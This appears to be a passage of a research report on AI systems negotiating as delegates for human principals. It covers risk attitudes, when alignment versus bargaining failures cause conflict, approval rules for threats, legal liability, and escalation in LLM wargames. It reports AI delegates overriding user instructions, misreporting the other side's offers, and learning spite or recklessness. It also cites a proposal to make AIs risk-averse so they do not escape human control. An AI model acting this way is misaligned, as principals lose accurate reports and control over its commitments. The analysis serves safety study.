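Sourbut and colleagues illustrate the measures with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The cars rank the outcomes by speed and comfort, while their passengers have their own preferences.

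| First car | Second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the passengers average 2.5, compared with 5 if the first car had taken the beachfront road. An appendix to *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* gives the first car an individual alignment of one third and the second five sixths.

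Sourbut and colleagues prove that controlling the agents is not enough to protect their principals. They use a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The agents share their principals' preferences exactly and play without mistakes, yet the principals can lose almost everything at stake.

Agents with similar preferences can still produce bad outcomes for their principals. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a small bonus. Both want the sums to be high, but each gains by naming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest sum allowed. As the number of possible sums grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical while the principals' loss approaches the maximum. Perfect control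 and perfect collective capability together guarantee an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off. That outcome may still not give the principals the highest total payoff, because the agents may weight the parties differently than the principals' payoffs would.

Sourbut and colleagues combine these problems in a formula for the principals' loss compared with the best they could have had:

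loss ≤ misalignment + (agents' mistakes + failure to cooperate) + remainder.

The remainder covers the difference in weights. Because the formula is an inequality, its right-hand side is an upper limit on the loss, and its parts are not shares of what the principals actually lost. In the car example, the passengers lose 2.5 on average, but the limit is about 3.67, with 2.33 for misalignment and 1.33 for everything else. Of that 1.33, the part for failure to cooperate can be anything from 0.33 to 1, depending on a constant that the formula doesn't specify. Yet if the first car had the same preferences as its passenger, it would take the beachfront road and the whole loss would disappear.

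The formula is better for finding what could go wrong than for explaining what went wrong. In randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues found that the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures, and that alignment mattered more than capability in an example with small games. They found capability much harder to estimate from data. If two agents always fail to cooperate, their record doesn't show what they could have achieved together, so an evaluator has to change something about the negotiation and run it again to find out.

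### Why good intentions may not prevent a conflict

Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, considers why highly capable AI systems might fight at all. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) The essay is part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between such systems. To decide whether a conflict is unendorsed, they ask what the principals would have thought of it on reflection when they deployed the AI, not when the AI started the fight.

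Clifton first discusses conflict where another outcome would have been better for all the agents by their own standards. Two familiar causes are private information that the agents have reason to hide and promises they can't make credible. AI systems might overcome both, for example by letting the other side inspect a copy of themselves. The third cause is miscoordination. Two agents may commit to incompatible demands before either learns what the other has done, and being better at making commitments doesn't help with that.

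Conflict can also hurt the principals without hurting the agents. A purely spiteful agent gains from the other side's losses, and an unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept a settlement it dislikes. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely, but places them at one end of a range of conflict-prone preferences that also includes a taste for risk. Milder versions make private information, weak promises and miscoordination more dangerous, because they leave fewer agreements that both agents prefer to fighting. This is probably the best general argument for expecting alignment and bargaining to fail together.

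The two delegates with an r of 2 show how an agent's standards can differ from its principal's. No fixed division of the money is better for both delegates than fighting, so the fight is not wasteful by their standards, although both principals would have preferred an even split. If the delegates can toss a coin for the money instead, the fight is wasteful by their standards too. But Clifton notes that a lottery also needs enforcement, because the loser may fight anyway.

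The last essay in the series argues that intent alignment is not enough to prevent unendorsed conflict. An AI that is trying to do what its principal wants can still start one if it lacks some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstands what its principal wants in a dispute, and if consulting the principal fails to correct the problem. Consultation might fail because a disaster has left the humans unable to intervene, or because dealing with the AI has gradually distorted their preferences.

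An alignment failure, as this report uses the term, can occur without any bad intention. The final-offer example shows how a missing skill can cause one. Suppose that B will accept 20 with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise needs 51. A delegate that shares its principal's r of 0.5 and can learn nothing more should offer 20 and accept a 25 per cent chance of a fight. But its principal would pay up to about 10 for a reliable way to check B's limit first. If such a check is available for 5 and the delegate never thinks of it, the delegate will cause fights that its principal would have paid to avoid. It is intent-aligned, because it means well, but not faithful, because its principal would have bought the check. A delegate that sincerely misjudges its principal's attitude to risk is also intent-aligned but not faithful.

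The series also argues that intent alignment may not be necessary, because developers might make an AI less prone to conflict even if they fail to give it the right goals. The essay gives a hypothetical example in which two AI systems train in the same environment and the developers keep whichever scores higher. Each system then gains from lowering the other's score, which may teach it spite. Ending the competition would remove that pressure, whatever other goals the systems had learned.

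Competition can favour a taste for risk in the same way. Suppose that a developer trains ten delegates on the problem of dividing 100 and keeps the one with the highest score. Nine always accept a sure 50, and the tenth always fights, which gives it a 50% chance of getting 80 and otherwise nothing. The tenth averages 40 but has the highest score half the time. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni are cautious about how much such changes could achieve, because steering a misaligned AI in any particular direction looks difficult. But removing a reward for recklessness is easier than teaching an AI exactly how much risk each principal would take.

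### Replacing one part at a time

An evaluator can test the three verdicts by rerunning the negotiation, changing one part at a time, and seeing whether it still breaks down. In the first run, the evaluator replaces only A's delegate with a faithful one, and in the second, only B's. In the third, the evaluator keeps both original delegates but tells each side what the other would accept. If the parties were also unable to enforce a promise, the evaluator should give them a binding contract in a further run.

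If replacing the delegate with a faithful one prevents the breakdown, but changing the information or the contract does not, alignment failed. If the reverse is true, bargaining failed. If either change alone is enough, both failed. No perfectly faithful AI exists, but the principal can stand in for one by answering the delegate's questions without knowing how the negotiation ended.

The table applies the test to four cases based on earlier calculations. In case 1, both principals are risk-neutral. In case 2, both have an r of 0.5. In cases 3 and 4, A's principal has an r of 0.5, B's delegate is faithful, and any need for 51 is that of B's principal. The percentages are chances of breakdown.

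| Case | Original | Faithful delegate for A | Faithful delegate for B | Limits known | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's delegate has an r of 4, B's is faithful | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | Alignment failure on A's side |
| Both delegates have an r of 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Alignment failures on both sides |
| Both delegates are faithful, q = 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0% | Bargaining failure |
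| A's delegate is risk-neutral, q = 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 60% | 0% | Joint failure |

In the first case, A's delegate needs 67.3 and B's needs 40, so no division satisfies both, and only replacing A's delegate helps. In the second case, each delegate needs 56.6, and replacing either one restores a range of agreements. This second fight occurred only because both delegates' risk attitudes differed from those of the people they represent, but it is not a joint failure in the sense used here, because both causes are failures of alignment. Telling the delegates each other's limits would only confirm that no division satisfies both.

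The third case is a bargaining failure, but it is not an unendorsed conflict if there was no way to check B's limit, because A's principal would have made the same low offer at those odds and accepted the same chance of a fight. An evaluator should therefore ask separately whether the principals endorsed the risk and what caused the breakdown.

In the fourth case, a faithful delegate would have offered 51, and so would the risk-neutral one if it had known that B needed 51. Either change removes the whole 60 per cent, so whichever problem the evaluator corrects first, the gap in risk attitudes or the missing information, appears to account for all of it and the other for none. Blaming each for 30 points would be a convention, since nothing in the negotiation corresponds to that division.

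Other results can be partly divided between the two failures. In Florida State University's example of a nation that seizes territory without knowing what its opponent will tolerate, a risk-neutral nation ran a 40 per cent risk of war and one with an r of 0.5 ran a 16 per cent risk. Suppose a delegate is risk-neutral and its principal has an r of 0.5. Neither would risk war if it knew the opponent's limit. The missing information alone explains 16 of the 40 percentage points, because a delegate with the principal's risk attitude would have run that risk too. The other 24 points required both the missing information and the gap in risk attitudes, so they can't be divided between the two.

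### Where the test can mislead

Correcting one cause at a time fails as a test when either cause is enough to produce a breakdown. Suppose A's delegate has an r of 2 in the final-offer example, and q is 0.75. It offers 20, and the negotiation breaks down 25 per cent of the time. A faithful delegate would make the same offer, so replacing the delegate changes nothing. Revealing B's limit also changes nothing, because A's delegate needs 56.6 and can't get that when B needs 51. The evaluator might conclude that neither the delegate nor the missing information mattered, yet correcting both would prevent every breakdown.

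None of the three verdicts quite fits this case. Alignment failure alone does not explain the fight, because a faithful delegate would have fought too, but A's delegate was still unfaithful, and either fault was enough to cause the fight without the other. The evaluator should report both faults as sufficient causes and warn the principal that fixing only one will not prevent a fight like this. To find such cases, the evaluator has to make the changes in pairs as well as one at a time.

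The choice of baseline can change the verdict. In the fourth case, the faithful delegate offers 51 because A's principal has an r of 0.5. If the principal's r is actually 0.8, a faithful delegate would also offer 20 and fight 60 per cent of the time, and the joint failure becomes a bargaining failure. A price list can easily fail to distinguish those two values, so an evaluator should repeat the test across the range of values consistent with the principal's answers and report the verdict as uncertain if it changes within that range.

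If the principal deliberately chose the gap in risk attitudes, the baseline should instead be the delegate the principal meant to send. Suppose A's principal understood the odds and picked a risk-neutral delegate to win better terms. The gap still helped cause the fight, but the delegate did what its principal wanted. Calling this an alignment failure would let the principal blame the AI for the principal's own strategy.

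The causes may also depend on one another. In *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) models a leader who relies on an intelligence agency that favours war. Suppose the leader's country is equally likely to have a 75 or a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize of 100 in a war that costs each side 10. The rival knows which is true and would accept 15 in the first case and 40 in the second. The agency also knows, but it values victory at one and a half times its true worth, so it prefers war to the peaceful bargain in both cases and always reports that the chance is 75 per cent.

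The leader, who learns nothing from such a report, can offer 40 and keep 60, or offer 15 and average 62.5. A risk-neutral leader offers 15, which leads to war half the time. Under the substitution test, this is a joint failure, because either an honest agency or a better-informed leader would have prevented the war. But the leader was uninformed only because the agency was dishonest. The same could happen to a user whose AI misreports the other side's offers, and an evaluator who treated the user's ignorance as a separate cause would be too lenient on the AI.

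A change can prevent a breakdown without identifying a fault. In the first of the four cases, B could have avoided the fight by sending a delegate with an r below about 0.77, which would have accepted less than the 32.7 that A's delegate was willing to leave. But B's principal would rather have fought than take so little. The test therefore uses only faithful replacements. Otherwise, any party that could have prevented a conflict by giving in would count as at fault.

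The two delegates with an r of 2 contribute equally to causing their fight, but their principals may not be equally to blame. For example, one principal may have tested its delegate and ignored the result, while the other relied on a supplier's false assurance that its delegate was cautious.

The easiest remedy may have little to do with what caused the fight or who is to blame. In the joint failure, the fight required both A's faulty delegate and the missing information about B's limit. A should correct the delegate because it can do so at once, whereas learning B's limit depends on B, which may have reason to hide it. In the bargaining failure, no delegate is faulty, and the easiest remedy may be a rule that lets a delegate improve a rejected offer before any fight begins. This rule could also help in the joint failure, because a risk-neutral delegate whose offer of 20 had failed would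 rather give B 51 than fight.

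## Limiting what the AI may threaten or commit to

A limit on an AI negotiator helps only if it addresses the cause of the conflict. If the cause was a difference between the AI's attitude to risk and the principal's, the principal should find out whether the AI had a poor description of their attitude or ignored a good one. One way is to rerun the decision with a dozen of the principal's past choices in the prompt. If the AI then does what the principal would have done, it only needed better information. If it still takes more risk than the principal would, it needs to be trained further or replaced.

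These remedies don't repair a bargaining failure, and limiting a faithful delegate can leave its principal worse off. Suppose again that B will accept 20 with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise needs 51. A rule that forced A's delegate to offer 51 would end the fights, but A's principal would get a sure 49 instead of a gamble worth about 61 to someone with an r of 0.5. The parties lack a way to show each other their limits or, in other disputes, a contract that makes promises binding. In a joint failure, either kind of remedy would prevent the conflict.

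### Moves the delegate may make alone

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that a principal willing to let an AI make every possible decision must expect that they would agree with its preferences if they learned what it believes and values. Handing over only certain decisions requires much less agreement, and can make sense even with a misaligned AI if it is better informed than the principal. The proof assumes that the principal and the AI both maximize expected utility, which language models do only roughly.

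In the final-offer example, A's principal, with an r of 0.5, would make the low offer if the chance of breakdown were below about 43 per cent. A risk-neutral delegate would make it if the chance were below about 77 per cent. They disagree only between those two figures, so the delegate could be required to seek approval only in that range. If every chance of breakdown were equally common, about a third of the decisions would go to the principal.

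Few principals will know both values of r and the odds this precisely. Most will have to sort moves by type, perhaps like this:

| Move | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Ordinary offers and counteroffers within the principal's limits | The delegate |
| A deadline, a "final" offer or a refusal to continue | The delegate if the added risk is small, otherwise the principal |
| A threat to sue, cancel a contract or go public | The principal, who approves the exact wording |
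| Carrying out such a threat | The principal, in a separate decision |
| Any kind of move that nobody has tested | The principal |

The last row is there because a capable AI may get into situations its principal would never have faced, as Herrmann and colleagues point out.

Writing these rules into the prompt is a weak way to enforce them, since a delegate in Pan and colleagues' study called a target "non-negotiable" against its user's instructions. It is safer to have separate software hold any message containing a deadline or a threat until the principal approves it. The principal can also withhold the means of carrying out a threat, such as the login needed to cancel a contract.

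### Why approving the final deal comes too late

A principal might let the AI negotiate freely and then approve or reject the deal. This protects against a bad price, but not against a threat that drives the buyer away. In the bicycle example, the ultimatum drove away 15 buyers in 100, leaving the seller no deal to approve in those negotiations. The seller would see only the other 85 deals, of which 70 were at the full $720. The ultimatum would appear to get the full price 82 per cent of the time and to lose no buyers.

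Rejecting the deal doesn't undo a threat the delegate has already made. The buyer has heard it, may have told other people, and now also faces a seller who has backed out. The principal therefore has to approve a threat before the delegate sends it. The request should include the exact wording, a milder alternative, and the estimated odds of each. It should also quote the other side's last message in full, because delegates sometimes misreport offers. If the principal doesn't answer in time, the delegate should leave its last offer open and not send the threat.

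Approval takes time, and the person approving may make the AI's proposals worse. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent*, where 243 people in groups of three played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On every turn, players could use the AI or act alone. The table compares the groups' joint gains with those of earlier groups who had no AI and reached 53.7 per cent of the largest possible gain.

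| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI did | Proposed a move, which the player could change | Commented on the player's own draft | Made the move, with no veto |
| Change in joint gain (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The gain with the delegate is only suggestive. Its p-value was 0.033 on its own and 0.10 after a correction for making three comparisons.

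Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players edited 29 per cent of the adviser's offers, more often to make the trade smaller than to make it larger, and about 70 per cent of those who consulted the coach kept their draft unchanged. But this explanation doesn't fit all of their figures. Adviser and delegate games had about the same number of accepted AI offers, and these created almost as much joint gain per trade in adviser games (3.20) as in delegate games (3.29). The larger difference was in offers that players made without the AI, which created 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. The researchers acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate.

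The players also had only 60 seconds a turn and spent about 10 of them waiting for the AI, so they reviewed its proposals in a hurry. Nobody could make a threat, and a rejected offer only used up a turn. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks review may have in a setting where it has no disaster to prevent. This is a reason to let a delegate make ordinary offers without review, but not to let it issue ultimatums that way.

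Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise called "draft-and-hold", in which the system shows the user a proposed trade and sends it unless the user objects. That would suit ordinary offers. The system should send a threat only if the user approves it, because a user who was asleep or in a meeting has not agreed to anything.

### A risk limit that changes with the stakes

Some principals will want to give the delegate a numerical limit, such as "never accept more than a 43 per cent chance of breakdown". This is the right limit for A's principal in the final-offer example, but only while the safe offer leaves that principal with 49.

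As before, the low offer leaves A with 80 if B accepts and with a fight worth a sure 20 if B refuses. If the safe offer leaves A with s, the highest acceptable chance of breakdown is

(√80 − √s) / (√80 − √20).

| What the safe offer leaves | Highest acceptable chance of breakdown |
|---|---|
| 40 | 59% |
| 49 | 43% |
| 60 | 27% |
| 70 | 13% |

A fixed limit of 43 per cent on the chance of breakdown can be too lenient or too strict. Suppose B needs at most 40 instead of 51, so the safe offer leaves the principal 60. If the low offer carries a 35 per cent chance of breakdown, the limit allows it, although it is worth only about 54 to the principal. If the safe offer leaves 40 and the chance of breakdown is 50 per cent, the limit blocks a gamble worth 45.

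The limit also depends on how much damage a breakdown would do. If the fight left both sides with nothing, the limit for a safe offer of 49 would fall from 43 to 22 per cent.

A better instruction is to take a risk only if its certainty equivalent, calculated with the principal's r, is higher than the value of the best sure alternative. The delegate can then recalculate whenever the offers change. The delegate also needs a limit on total risk across the negotiation, because small risks accumulate.

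Either kind of limit depends on the delegate's own estimate of the odds, so an overoptimistic delegate can obey it and still cause too many fights. The principal should check the estimates against results. If the delegate gave each of 200 moves a 10 per cent chance of ending the talks, about 20 should have done so. If 50 did, the delegate is underestimating the risk and the limit isn't giving the intended protection.

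### Deciding what happens after a breakdown

The safest rule is that a delegate that fails to reach a deal may only stop negotiating and report back. The principal then decides whether to sue, cancel a contract or make a new offer. In Segendorff's model, principals were better off when they kept this decision for themselves, although each had a reason to hand it to a delegate. The drawback is that the delegate's threats become less believable, because the other side knows that a person may reconsider.

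Withdrawing a commitment involves the same trade-off, because a commitment works because it is hard to take back. A principal can limit the danger by giving every commitment an end date and an exact trigger. "This is our last offer until Friday" is still firm, but it expires without anyone having to back down.

The law may not let a principal take back something the AI has agreed to. The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in 2024, is a text that states can enact as it stands or adapt. Article 7 attributes what an automated system does to the person who uses it, even if the result is surprising, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

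Article 8 is an optional exception. It prevents the other side from relying on an action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The accompanying guide says the article also covers actions during negotiations. The guide counts an action as unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms, had they known of the action from the outset.

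This exception would probably help a firm whose AI agreed to pay a hundred times the market price, since the seller should have noticed something was wrong. It would rarely help a firm whose AI went slightly over a secret budget. A firm that had seen its AI issue ultimatums in testing could hardly say later that it had no reason to expect one. Article 8 can stop a seller from enforcing a contract, but it can't undo the damage when an AI's threat makes a buyer walk away.

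Secret limits may also fail under the older doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a principal to what an outsider reasonably believed the agent was allowed to do. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that courts should apply this doctrine to customer-service chatbots, because customers can't tell which of a chatbot's promises the business authorised. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists work mainly on making an agent do what its principal wants, and neglect both loyalty and the third parties who deal with the agent. A principal should therefore tell the other side at the start what the AI may not do, for example that no agreement is binding until a named person signs it. This notice would also make the second condition of Article 8 easier to meet.

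Businesses can settle these questions by contract without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Under one option, a party is bound by an "unexpected outcome" unless it promptly notifies the other side.

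The draft offers several definitions of an unexpected outcome. One covers any action outside the limits stated in the contract, and another covers any action that departs from the user's chosen settings. The first is safer for AI negotiators because both sides can check it. Under the second, a party that regretted a deal could cite a setting the other side had never seen.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

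Limits on what an AI negotiator may do are easier to maintain if it seldom tries to exceed them. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested two simple ways to make a model less likely to escalate. They reran part of the 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which eight invented nations, all played by one model, choose from 27 actions each day for 14 days. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for moves such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They ran each version ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model that has had little safety training.

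One method was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The other was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | – | 8% |
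| Request to plan how to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation request, violent actions fell by more than 80 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original runs to none.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario can't support so broad a claim. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so a nation that surrendered everything would have looked like a success. The request to balance objectives and risk, which is closer to what a principal wants from a faithful delegate, had about half the effect.

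Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its likeliest answer more often, much as a higher β did in Wang and colleagues' formula. It leaves r unchanged and doesn't make the model more cautious in general. If a model makes a single draw between escalating and holding back, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces a 20 per cent chance of escalation to about 6 per cent, but raises an 80 per cent chance to about 94 per cent. A principal should therefore check what the model usually does before lowering its temperature.

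### Training an AI to be risk-averse

A more ambitious idea is to make the AI itself cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes this for a different purpose, to defend against an AI with goals its developers never intended. Such an AI might try to escape human control because it has little to lose. The paper proposes paying AIs for cooperating and training them so that each additional dollar matters less to them than the one before.

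The suggested utility of a wealth of w dollars is

1 − e^(−0.01w),

which never exceeds 1. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and that there is a 51 per cent chance of people paying what they promise. The rebellion is then worth at most 0.5, even if it would win the whole universe. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is more than 0.5 once x reaches $394. At the same odds, a risk-neutral AI would demand about 98 per cent of the universe.

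This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to bargaining, because the AI is cautious about its own wealth, not its principal's. If it earns a flat fee, its caution gives it no reason to avoid a fight whose losses would fall only on the principal. Even if it treated the principal's money as its own, it could still be too bold. In the example of dividing 100, it would value the fight at about 32, whereas a principal with an r of 0.5 would value it at 20. It would also make the low final offer when the chance of breakdown was as high as 59 per cent, whereas the principal would accept at most 43 per cent.

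Forethought argues that the right payments can give a risk-averse AI any attitude to its user's wealth. Hedge funds do something similar when they use bonuses to make cautious traders less cautious with the fund's money. For a principal who ends up with x dollars and has an r of 0.5, one suitable payment is

−100 × ln(1 − 0.01 × √x).

The AI gets nothing if the principal gets nothing, $7.26 if the principal gets $49, and $9.37 if the principal gets $80. When the principal gets x dollars, the AI's utility from its payment is 0.01 × √x, so it ranks every gamble exactly as the principal does. But whoever writes the formula must already know the principal's r, which is the hard part. The AI must also care about the money and expect to receive it.

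The proposal may be more useful against a counterparty that tries to bribe the AI, because a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than how large it is. If the AI sees a 51 per cent chance that its principal will pay it $394 and at most a 50 per cent chance that the counterparty will pay, no bribe is large enough. But if it sees a 60 per cent chance that the counterparty will pay, a bribe of about $180 would be enough.

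Forethought reports early experiments in which caution learned from small gambles carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. Wang and colleagues' training on money lotteries changed risk attitudes much less outside finance than within it. A developer who trains a negotiator on gambles should therefore test it on threats and deadlines as well as on larger sums.

### Facing a bolder negotiator

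The main objection to all these limits is that a visibly cautious delegate invites pressure from a bold one. In the example of dividing 100, a delegate with an r of 0.3 accepts anything above 8 to avoid the fight, so an opponent who knows this can demand almost 92. Restraint may also have hurt GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games, where it rarely passed the tactical nuclear level and lost every game against another model.

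This is a good argument against making a delegate as cautious as possible, but a weaker one against giving it its principal's risk attitude. A delegate with its principal's r of 0.5 refuses anything below 20, so the opponent gains nothing by demanding more than 80. Under Nash's solution, though, it gets 38.5 against a risk-neutral opponent, while a bolder delegate might get 50. A principal unwilling to lose that 11.5 can choose a bolder delegate, but should first find out how many more breakdowns to expect.

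Publishing a limit on threats doesn't have to reveal how little the principal would accept. A firm can announce that its AI may not set deadlines or cancel contracts without a manager's approval, and still keep its lowest price secret. Limits on the power to concede can even help a negotiator, as with Schelling's buyer whose board had authorised only $16,000.

The other reply is to limit both sides. Two risk-neutral delegates split the 100 just as evenly as two faithful ones, but with less room for mistakes. Both principals therefore gain by agreeing to keep their delegates faithful, although each would gain more by secretly breaking the agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner drafted terms that address part of this problem. Each party warrants that its system's settings match the contract's limits, and can be liable if they do not.

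It is hard to prove what settings another firm used, so it would be more reliable to enforce the limits in the channel that carries the messages. An online marketplace can include the same terms in its rules, which bind every user, and could then refuse to transmit a threat that the rules forbid, whichever side's AI wrote it. Rival states have no such marketplace and would need inspections to trust each other's limits. A state that can't inspect its rival's AI can still make sure its own AI represents it faithfully, and can reserve for itself the decision to carry out a threat.
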